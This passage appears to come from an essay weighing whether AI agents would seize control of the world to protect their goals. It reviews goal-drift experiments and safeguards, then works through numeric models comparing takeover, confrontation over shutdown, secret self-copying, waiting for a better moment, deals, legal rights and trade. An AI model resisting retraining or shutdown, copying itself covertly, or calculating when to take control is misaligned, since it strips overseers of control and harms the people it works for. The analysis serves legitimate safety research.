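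The theorem has a narrow scope, though. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and that nobody else modifies the agent. It also doesn't rule out the chess machine tampering with the program that reports its wins, since that changes the evidence without changing the goal. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the formal results as conditional and the agents in them as idealized. It lists as an open question how well goals would survive when systems built on language models keep revising the mechanism by which they improve.

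### Goals that stop making sense

A careful agent might also discover that the world doesn't contain the things its goal is about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer use its goal to judge which situations are better.

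De Blanc's remedy is to translate the goal. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. A program searches for a map between the old and new models of the corridor that lets each predict events in the other as accurately as possible. The best map from ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The goal survived, with a value of 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else. But if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same map would have given 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one, so the agent would have partly valued a square that its old model did not contain.

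De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models of the world. Owning the corridor would not have helped the agent, and a sole ruler of the world would face the same problem whenever its science improved.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that there could be a complete goal to translate. So many variables interact in the real world that no physical computer could evaluate all the combinations, so nobody can write down a complete utility function. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly answer this by suggesting that we store a mind that can judge each case as it comes up, instead of a list of judgments. But the stored mind still has to interpret cases that its makers never imagined, and its values could shift as it does so.

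Heylighen also holds that language models have no goals of their own to protect, because their goals come from users' prompts. If so, we can learn from today's models how well a system sticks to an assigned goal, but we can learn much less about how well it would protect goals of its own.

### Measurements of goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a fund in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each model a goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Emails and news articles then pushed it toward the opposite goal, though none directly ordered it to switch. The drift score measures how much smaller a share of the budget went into stocks that suited the assigned goal than in a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 percent, the score would be 0.2.

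Over 30 simulated quarters, models with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with a plainly worded emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably.

In a harder version, the model first had to pursue profit as a temporary means, then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, though after the longest phases it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks.

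Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instructions explained little of it. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behavior, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

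Later models resist the pressure much better, but they can still drift when they continue another model's run. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment, and every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the models continue, for ten steps, a recorded run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. In a simulated emergency room, nearly all the models recovered, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

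A single drift score can also hide different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has lost its intention from one that still has the intention but has lost track of the object it concerns. An agent that seems to drift may also be following a different value. The programming agents that dropped an instruction for the sake of privacy failed at their assigned goal, but they arguably kept a value from training.

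Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, examined drift by having six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. All 54 runs started from an empty prompt. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring, even in a run where GPT-4o produced 101 versions. The wording was much less stable. When GPT-4o tried to improve itself, about 30 percent of the distinct words in a typical version were new. This is some evidence that values can outlast extensive rewriting, but it concerns the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

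The models also judged their own edits poorly. GPT-4o called one revision that mostly swapped adjectives and section labels a "remarkable evolution". A realistic agent in the theorem knows in advance what a change to itself will do, but GPT-4o could not reliably tell even after making the change.

Changes to a model's weights are harder to reverse than changes to its prompt. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models trained on their own output became less safe even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and that further safety training did not fully repair them. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), such changes can spread across a model's parameters and pass to its successors through the data it generates, which makes them hard to trace. In the experiments by Hao and Ho, several retrained models tended to build a successor as a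 continuation of themselves when they had the chance, but this tendency does not ensure that the successor will keep their goals.

Controlling its surroundings would help an agent somewhat here. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that keep learning after release and come to follow immediate feedback from their surroundings instead of the constraints they learned in training. A dominant agent could decide what feedback it received, but it would have to know which feedback was harmless, and the self-training results suggest that this is hard to tell from the data.

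### Remedies for internal drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution run by AI systems could keep its values from drifting. They begin with error-corrected storage. If the institution keeps many copies of its data, the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. It can protect its calculations similarly, by running each part on several machines and using the most common result. A calculation of *w* operations then takes roughly *w* log *w* operations, which is practical even for very large calculations.

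Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of advanced AI. If so, learning could change an agent's values even if its hardware never made an error. If the agent's goals were instead stored in a separate file that learning never changed, reliable storage would be nearly enough to preserve them.

The institution could respond by resetting its systems. For an important decision, it would start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell that copy only what it needed to know. But a copy from the distant past might need to learn a great deal, and the way it learned might sway its judgment. So the institution could start several copies, present the facts to each in a different order, and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts depended on the order, the institution would have a reason to suspect drift. It would have another if a less informed copy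 read an accurate summary of what a well-informed copy wanted and thought it broke a rule that the less informed copy never wanted broken.

Some work requires long experience, so the institution cannot keep resetting the systems that do it. For these systems, the plan relies on cross-checks. An AI researcher that had spent years on a problem would need copies of itself that had spent much less time on it to approve each new design.

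Such checks can miss gradual drift if they compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose each upgrade shifts a system's values by 0.4 percent in the same direction, and an alarm sounds when a check finds a shift of more than 1 percent. Checks against the previous version never set off the alarm, even after a hundred upgrades have shifted the values by 40 percent, while checks against the original set it off at the third upgrade. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for making self-improvement safer, measures drift from the initial model.

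Majority votes among copies can remove random drift. If the copies still disagree, the institution can limit what they encounter. It could settle a troubling dilemma with a safe but second-best choice, then build simple filters to keep the argument away from its systems. It could go further and forbid philosophy or stop technological progress. Even an incoherent set of values could last if nobody was allowed to examine it.

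Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift in these ways, but they admit they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of it.

### When copies fail together

Storing data in many places and voting among copies both work only to the extent that errors are independent. Suppose each of three copies has a 1 percent chance of drifting before a decision. The vote goes wrong only if at least two have drifted. If they drift independently, the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. If one cause makes all three drift at once, the chance is 1 percent, the same as with a single copy.

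As copies are added, even a small shared risk soon accounts for most of the remaining errors. If 0.1 percentage points of each copy's 1 percent error rate come from a cause that affects every copy, and the rest is independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.12 percent of the time. With eleven independent copies, the chance of a wrong majority would be about one in two billion, but the shared cause keeps it at 0.1 percent however many copies vote. At that rate, an institution is more likely than not to make at least one wrong decision in 700.

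Fresh copies of one mind share every flaw in the original's training, and any argument that would have convinced the original would convince them too. The experiment by Menon and colleagues gives a small example of a shared cause, in which a single bad record led several different models astray. Giving the copies different backgrounds makes their errors less alike, so a weakness that shows up only under some backgrounds is easier to notice, but every copy will still have any weakness in the original itself. The institution could let quite different minds vote, but then it would need some assurance that they all had the same goal.

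The checks can fail in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a dangerous argument may change the testers who study it. They hope that a few unaffected testers would raise the alarm, which again assumes that the argument does not persuade everyone.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, that living forever does not give anyone stable values. This is a reply to the many arguments for lock-in that start from the fact that software need not die. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but people keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots". Individual humans change their values within a lifetime. Hanson also doubts that advanced AI will have "value modularity", meaning values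 that stay separate from everything else the system learns.

Hanson is right that immortality is not enough, but his examples change for different reasons. An old program stops working largely because the machines and formats around it have changed, even if the program itself has not. A ruler who could keep those machines and formats the same would prevent much of this. Firms and nations change partly because new people replace the old ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems that never aged would not need successors for that reason.

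Hanson's best example is the individual human, whose values change without anyone replacing the person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute this to hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. They suggest that people evolved to respond to such things because it was useful, and that designers who understood how an AI system's goals form could leave most of these responses out. The exception is the response to new arguments, since a system must keep learning to be of much use. If Hanson is right about modularity, the values of an AI that learns freely could drift as people's do, and keeping them stable would depend on resets, cross-checks and limits on learning.

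### Whether dominance adds to the danger inside

Dominance could make internal drift worse, because an agent that runs the world needs many more copies than one that runs a factory, and each copy has its own experiences. Some goals also make copies rivals from the start. If someone copied a human mind that cared about its own happiness, each copy would care about a different person's happiness. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that one central source should interpret the goal for every copy, which would keep the copies in agreement but create a single point of failure. To guard against that, they would add more interpreters, which would have to resolve their disagreements before anyone acted on their interpretations.

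A dominant agent may also last longer and build more successors. Suppose each new generation has a 0.1 percent chance of an unnoticed change of goal. After a thousand generations, the chance of at least one such change is 63 percent. Control might give the agent time to test each generation more thoroughly and make the risk per generation ten times smaller. But if the agent also had time for ten thousand generations, the total risk would be 63 percent again. Ten thousand generations would take a million years at one per century. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over that period, the risk at each handover would have to be less than about one in a million.

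Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would help rebels, even if they had good uses. It might also avoid weapons that would do great harm if the singleton broke up. Having no rivals would allow it to forgo both, but it would have to do so because it would still face the threats of rebellion and breakup.

There is also a good case that control reduces internal drift. An agent in a race has to deploy successors before it fully understands them, while an agent without rivals can spend a century studying each one first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a dominant institution could use slow and very inefficient methods to make its systems loyal, because it could stop anyone from using faster but less reliable systems. It would also have no enemies looking for an argument that misleads every copy of a system at once.

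Most remedies for drift require an agent to control only its own computers. It can store its goals redundantly, reset itself, compare itself with the original and hold votes without ruling anyone else. But stopping all progress is safe only for an agent that has no rivals or can make them stop too, because rivals that kept learning would soon be able to overpower it. In this case, control of its surroundings protects the agent from an internal threat, because it no longer needs to expose itself to new ideas to survive.

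This protection is most useful to an agent whose goal requires little further knowledge, such as keeping a monument standing. An agent that wants to discover as much as possible could not use it and still pursue that goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also point out that a civilization that stopped its technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

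## Cheaper ways to protect goals than controlling the world

An agent threatened by people or other machines can often protect its goals without ruling anyone. It might store a copy of itself, make a bargain or move away. The cost premise is that controlling the world is a better choice than any of these, once the agent has weighed the drawbacks and risks. Sharadin's argument implies that nobody can judge this premise without knowing what else the agent could do.

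### The comparison

Suppose a bid for control succeeds with probability *p*. By the agent's present goals, success is worth *G* and failure is worth *F*, and the attempt uses up *K* either way. If the best alternative has an expected value of *B*, the agent should make the bid only if

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *K* > *B*.

Suppose an agent has a modest defense that works 90 percent of the time. The outcome is worth 60 to the agent if the defense works and nothing if it fails, so the expected value is 54. Trying to take control of the world instead would be worth 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the attempt used no resources, it would need a better than 54 percent chance of success to beat the defense. If it used up 10 units of value, it would need a better than 64 percent chance.

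The threshold also depends on how bad failure would be. If a failed bid still left the agent with 20, a 42.5 percent chance of success would be enough. If failure were worth −50, perhaps because the developers would then build machines that work against the agent's goal, the agent would need a chance above 69 percent.

The example values control at 100 and the modest defense at 60, and this difference needs an explanation. If both options kept the agent's goals equally safe, control would have to be worth more for some other reason, such as the resources it brings, which is a separate argument for seeking power. For an agent that wanted only to keep its goals safe, the modest defense might be worth 95 when it works. The bid for control would then need to succeed more than 85.5 percent of the time to be the better choice.

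In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly compares an AI's best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power in ways its makers did not intend, with its best non-rogue option. The AI's choice depends on four attitudes. *Satisfaction* is how much it likes the non-rogue option, and *ambition* is how much it values the power it would win by going rogue. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and *failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

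Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has a 50 percent chance of stealing $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name, and if she fails, she may be caught. Suppose she values her present life at 50, rich exile at 90 minus 20 for the lying and stealing, and failure at −40. The theft has an expected value of 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 40 = 15, which is less than 50, so she should not attempt it. Her chance of success would have to be above about 82 percent for the theft to be the better choice.

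Societies use both sides of this calculation to prevent crime. They make theft difficult and teach children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks that work on AI safety has concentrated too much on extreme cases, such as an AI that would be trustworthy with any amount of power, or safeguards that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. An AI with a decent alternative to taking over, some dislike of deception and a real chance of failing might leave humans in charge even if neither condition were met. Time matters too, since an AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may be unable to seize more computers and use them before the deadline.

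### A model with only two options

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when an AI would do better by confronting humans than by cooperating with them. The AI earns one unit of reward each time-step. While it cooperates, there is a fixed chance each step that humans will shut it down, after which it earns nothing more. If it confronts them, it takes a one-time penalty and misses one step's reward, but never faces shutdown again.

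Suppose each step counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step. Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. Confronting is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, minus any penalty for confronting. The AI should therefore confront if the penalty is less than about 48.75 steps' worth of reward. For a less patient AI, for which each step counts for 90 percent as much as the last, the threshold is only about 3.74, even if the risk of shutdown is 10 percent per step. If each step counted for half as much as the last and the risk were 50 percent, the AI would not confront even without a penalty.

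Saklakov concludes that without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans by default. This conclusion depends on assumptions that all favor fighting, namely that a takeover always succeeds, that shutdown destroys everything the AI cares about, and that there is no third option.

Each assumption can be relaxed using the same numbers. If a failed takeover leads to shutdown, even an attempt that uses no resources must succeed more than 51 percent of the time to be worthwhile, and one that uses resources worth 20 must succeed about 71 percent of the time.

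If a successor or a restored copy would go on serving the same goal half as well, shutdown is only a partial loss. Cooperation is then worth about 75, and the most value worth giving up for a takeover that is certain to succeed falls from 48.75 to about 24.

The last case adds a modest defense that cuts the risk of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step without interrupting the AI's work. Cooperation with this defense is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. A takeover that is certain to succeed is worth about 8 more, before subtracting its cost. So if the defense costs nothing, takeover beats cooperation only if it costs less than about 8, down from 48.75, and a takeover that costs nothing but might fail would need a success rate of about 92 percent.

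In Saklakov's analysis, if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, humans who know this will try to shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. The third option can change that result. An AI facing a takeover cost of 20 would fight in the original model, but not if it had the modest defense. To offer such a defense, however, humans would have to give up most of their readiness to shut the AI down, and the AI would have to believe they had done so.

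### Stored copies

The simplest defense against deletion is a copy. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

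A commitment like this preserves a model's goals as they stood at release. It does not protect the goals that a model has halfway through training, when developers are most likely to change them, and it includes no promise that anyone will run the stored model again. A copy that never runs cannot advance a goal that requires further action. Suppose an agent's uninterrupted future is worth 100 to it, a stored copy has a 30 percent chance of running again, and the delay would reduce the value of what the copy could achieve to 70. The copy is then worth 21 to the agent, which is 30 percent of 70. A copy would be worth more to an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, which can wait, than to one that wants to stop a particular forest from burning.

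An agent could also secretly make copies of itself. These would not depend on the developer's promise, but making them is already a rogue act in Carlsmith's sense, and it could fail. Developers who discovered a copy would have good reason to trust the agent less and watch it more closely. The copy would also have to run on a computer that somebody else probably owns.

### Usefulness to those in charge

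People rarely switch off a machine they depend on, but if an AI's goals differ from its owner's, being useful protects the AI much better than it protects those goals. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) compares an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent with a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The replacement is much more valuable to the owner, who will want to switch to it or reprogram the original AI. The more capable the AI is, the more the owner loses by letting it spend effort on its own goals.

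An AI might hope that if it performs well enough, its developers will see no need to change it. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith doubts that this would reliably preserve its goals. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, strengthening whatever led to better stacking. The altruist may well end up valuing neat bricks and caring less about the poor. Like Hanson, Carlsmith worries that values may not stay separate from skills.

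Another difficulty, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, is that good performance does not depend on any particular hidden goal. An AI that works hard now to make paperclips later performs no better than one that works hard now to make staples later, so nothing in the training keeps the first goal from changing. Even if the goal survives, waiting helps the AI achieve it only if the AI later gains enough freedom to act on it.

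An AI might still try the strategy even if these doubts about how well it works are justified. Salib and Goldstein note that, in tests, existing models have resisted attempts to change their goals.

### Deals with developers

A deal could protect more than usefulness does because its terms can specify the goal. A developer might promise an AI some computing time for its own projects, or to keep an unaltered copy of it, if the AI works honestly and reports where its goals differ from what the developer intended. The developer could then learn about a fault it might otherwise have missed, and the AI could get some of what it wants without a fight.

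The value of the deal depends on how likely the AI thinks the developer is to keep it. Suppose the deal is worth 60 if kept and nothing if broken. At 90 percent confidence its value is 54, as in the opening example. At 50 percent it is 30, so a bid for control that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails would need only a 30 percent chance of success to match it. At 10 percent the deal's value is 6, and a bid with a 7 percent chance would be rational. An AI that distrusts the developer can therefore have reason to take a desperate gamble even if the developer is sincere.

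Under present law, the AI would have little reason to trust promises made to it. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are property, so their owners can legally delete them, take anything they earn and break any promise made to them. A developer could place money or computers with an independent trustee, or build a record of keeping small promises before making large ones. Either would help somewhat, but a government could still override the trustee.

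### Rights against deletion and retraining

Salib and Goldstein ask whether the law could make such promises believable. They start with a game, set under today's law, between humans and an AI whose goals differ at least partly from human goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining, and an AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs.

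| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It supports the cost premise, at least for an AI that has no legal protection and some chance of winning.

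Salib and Goldstein base the payoffs on the assumptions that attacks can bring large gains but destroy resources, that attackers have an advantage over defenders, and that a war in which both sides attack is the most destructive. They also assume that the AI is moderately powerful, setting aside systems so weak that humans can switch them off and systems so strong that they could reliably overpower humanity. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help in this game, because the AI already expects the worst.

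The most direct way to protect an AI's goals would be a legal right not to be deleted and not to have its goals changed without its consent. In the model, this raises the AI's payoff when humans exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000), but humans still do better by exploiting it (3,500) than by leaving it alone (3,000). The outcome is peaceful, but the AI gets to do little for its goals. Its owner could leave it intact while giving nearly all the computers to a successor.

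This peace is fragile. The transfer must give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it from attacking, and it must leave humans with more than 3,000. When a one-sided attack on the AI is worth 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. If the attack were worth 3,999, the transfer would have to be below 999 to leave humans with enough and above 1,000 to keep the AI from attacking, so no such right could keep the peace.

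Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would trust humans to honor the right. Whatever the right gives the AI comes from humans, who are therefore tempted to take it back. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win. Historians have cited similar fears of a rising power as a cause of the Peloponnesian War and the First World War.

### Contracts

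Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A mere mutual promise not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked.

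In the model, each exchange gives both sides 3 units, and they can trade repeatedly. Attacking a peaceful partner gives the attacker 5,000 units but ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 units, so trading for long enough is worth more than a successful attack. Unlike the right against deletion, this arrangement involves no net loss for humans, so they have their own reason to uphold it.

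The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if the discount is very mild. If each exchange counts for 99.9 percent as much as the one before, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 units each before discounting totals 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, so no number of exchanges reaches 5,000. Reaching it requires a discount factor above 0.9994, which may be realistic if the two sides make thousands of trades a day. If each exchange were worth 30 units, a factor above 0.994 would be enough.

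The result also requires that neither side knows when trade will end. If both knew which exchange would be the last, each would plan to attack then. Expecting this, each would plan to attack just before the other did, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier exchange, so they would not trade at all.

Even under favorable assumptions, mutual attack remains possible, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. The AI should attack if it thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it should attack only if that probability is above 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that legal rights for AIs would help by publicly signaling that humans intend to trade.

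Contracts protect goals indirectly. The right to buy computing time doesn't stop anyone from retraining the buyer, though the right to sue might deter people from damaging it. But an AI that can spend its earnings on its goal today secures something that later retraining can't take away. If the book lover has paid for 1,000 books to go into a vault, they may stay there even after someone changes its goal.

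### Taking, taxing and trading

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks what a superintelligence would do if it cared nothing for humans and wanted something they own, such as zinc for paperclips. He begins with an AI that humans can still punish. It trades rather than steals if the threat of punishment is believable. The threat is believable only if punishing a theft would do humans less harm than tolerating it. If a theft does 5 units of harm and punishing it would do 8, they won't punish it.

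Thompson then considers an AI too strong to punish. If humans can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI, taking everything drives them away, so a patient AI will take only part of what they make. If they have nowhere to go, the AI still has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing much. Suppose the AI could take either 100 now and only 10 in each later period, or 40 in every period as a tax. Taxing is better if the AI values each period at more than two-thirds of the one before. At 90 percent, taxing is worth 400 in total and taking everything is worth 190.

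In the hardest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on, leaving little worth stealing, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. If trade would be worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans would be worth 30, it will pay as long as it values the later delivery at at least 60 percent of an immediate one. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

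These results are less relevant to the cost premise than they may seem. In the taxation model, the AI already controls the world, so the model explains why a ruler would limit what it takes from a captive population, but not why an AI would decline to rule. Thompson's AI faces no threat to its goals. Trade gets it zinc, but trade protects an agent's goals only by giving its partners something to lose if they change or remove the agent.

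The argument for taxing also assumes that production falls after a theft. If the AI could replace human workers with machines and collect 50 in every later period, taking everything would be better however patient the AI was. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work will remain valuable because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything may benefit from leaving some tasks to them, so that it can spend its own time on more valuable ones. They accept that this can fail. Suppose a worker's labor is worth 2 units to the AI, but the energy needed to keep the worker alive would be worth 5 in the AI's own machines. The AI would then gain by ending the arrangement.

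### Leaving for unclaimed resources

An agent might also protect its goals by moving somewhere nobody will interfere with it. Distance would put it out of reach of its developers' computers, and it would not have to defeat anyone first. Bostrom's self-reproducing probe shows how much an agent could gain this way when nobody opposes it.

Whether leaving helps depends on the goal. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi can do it near another star as well as here, but one that wants to save libraries would have to abandon them.

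Leaving is also difficult for the agents that most need protection. A program that its developers could retrain next week probably has no spacecraft, so it would have to buy or steal passage. Those who stay behind may not want to let it go, because it might claim resources they hoped to use later or return much stronger. An agreement about who gets which part of space could ease these fears, but an agreement that large would start to settle the future for everyone.

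### Promises, patience and cheap control

Most of these defenses depend on other people to keep the archive, honor the contract or allow the launch. They can also fail together. If an archive, a trust fund and a contract all depend on the same government, one emergency order could end all three, so an agent that has them all may be much less safe than it appears. The best reason to think control might be worth great effort and risk is that it would free the agent from relying on anyone's goodwill.

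But a bid for control usually puts the other defenses at risk. Developers who defeat a takeover attempt are unlikely to keep a copy of the agent or honor its contracts. In the opening example, the agent gives up a defense worth 54 when it makes its bid, and it gets nothing back if the bid fails.

In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that a misaligned AGI might well try to take over. Sharadin objects that takeover has drawbacks as well as benefits. They reply with an argument Dung made in 2024 that the benefits of disempowering humanity would be very high, and that a sufficiently superior AGI would find it easy, so the drawbacks would be small. Takeover could then be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduced the chance that someone changes the AGI's goals. They add that an AGI able to do many things at once could pursue its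 goal directly while also seeking power, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways. They consider the argument credible but not established.

Their point about the resources required is correct for a strong enough agent. If control were worth 100, succeeded 99 percent of the time and used resources worth 1, its expected value would be 98, compared with 54 for the modest defense. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI that can take over easily and in many ways hardly needs to consider failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Even a slight preference for having the world over its best alternative would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Salib and Goldstein also accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, but they think it would have to be powerful enough to win with almost no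 losses, before humans could destroy the resources it wanted, and have no use for human work.

The argument that an agent can use several methods at once is weaker. An attempted takeover can make an agent lose everything its peaceful methods would have secured, whereas drinking water doesn't endanger anyone's health. Combining a takeover with peaceful methods makes sense only if the takeover is nearly certain to work or nobody will notice the preparations.

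The comparison changes if the agent can bid for control later. Suppose a bid would succeed only 30 percent of the time today, but a modest defense has a 90 percent chance of keeping the agent safe for another year, when a bid would succeed 80 percent of the time. Waiting and bidding next year is then worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, compared with 30 for bidding now and 54 for relying on the modest defense for good. The defense may therefore only postpone the bid. Humans who foresee this have a reason to withdraw the defense early, and an AI that expects them to do so has less reason to wait.

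The agent's chance of taking over may also fall with time. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligence to appear in a world that already has many slightly weaker AI systems, some working to restrict it. If their work cuts the agent's chance of success from 30 to 20 percent, it has no reason to wait and attempt a takeover later, and its best option is a modest, reliable defense. Carlsmith warns that those systems might also cooperate with the superintelligence, which would make takeover easier.

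The cost premise is therefore false for an agent with a trustworthy defense and a serious risk of losing a fight, but it can be true for a weak agent without such a defense. If the agent's best alternative is a promise worth 60 that it expects to be kept only 5 percent of the time, it is rational to attempt a takeover that has a 4 percent chance of success and uses up nothing the agent values. The attempt will probably fail, so desperation can explain an attempted takeover without making lock-in likely.

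The premise is most plausible for an agent that could easily take over the world, but such an agent could probably also hide copies of itself well, bargain from a strong position or leave. Suppose these methods would keep its goals safe with 97 percent probability, control would do so with 99 percent probability, and safe goals are worth 100 units either way. Control is then the better choice if taking it reduces that value by 1 unit (98 against 97), but the worse choice if taking it reduces the value by 3 (96 against 97).

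## Seeking power for reasons other than protecting goals

Having an easy way to protect its goals removes only one of an AI agent's possible reasons for seizing control. An agent whose goals are already safe may still want the world's matter, energy and computers so that it can achieve more. Defenses such as stored copies, contracts and legal rights would not remove this motive, so lock-in could follow even if they all worked.

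The strength of the motive depends on what the agent wants. Suppose one agent wants a monument to stand undisturbed, and another wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Each can live in peace with 1 percent of the world's resources and a 97 percent chance of keeping its goal, or make a bid for control that brings everything if it wins and nothing if it loses. The monument needs hardly any resources, so the first agent should bid only if it is more than 97 percent likely to win. If the second agent's progress toward its goal is proportional to its resources, peace gives it an expected 0.97 percent of what full control would, so a bid with a 1 percent chance of winning is slightly better. If its progress grew with the square root of its resources, it would need about a 10 percent chance of winning.

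Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure", which set no limit in time or space, from closed-ended goals, such as "have fun tonight". They answer Sharadin's doubts about extreme resources by arguing that developers have strong incentives to build AI systems with open-ended goals, and that extreme resources would serve many of these goals better than moderate resources would.

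A closed-ended goal can also give an agent reason to acquire a lot of resources if the goal is hard to achieve. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) retells an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine turns the planet into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. If that chance were 20 percent with one data center and 60 percent with a planet full of them, the machine would have a strong reason to convert the planet.

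The agent's other values could still keep it from taking control. If it valued the digits it would gain from control at 50 and the harm to humans at 80, it would leave humans in charge. Thorstad uses the term *rapid swamping* for the opposite case, in which an agent values some goal so much that achievable progress on it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Thorstad doubts that training would produce agents with values that skewed. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that a machine may know what people want without being motivated to do it. An answer in a chat is better evidence that a model knows what people want than that it is motivated to do it.

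### Gathering distant resources to defend a small region

An agent with narrow goals may still have a use for a lot of resources. Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could use the material from its self-copying probes to build defenses, and also to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet.

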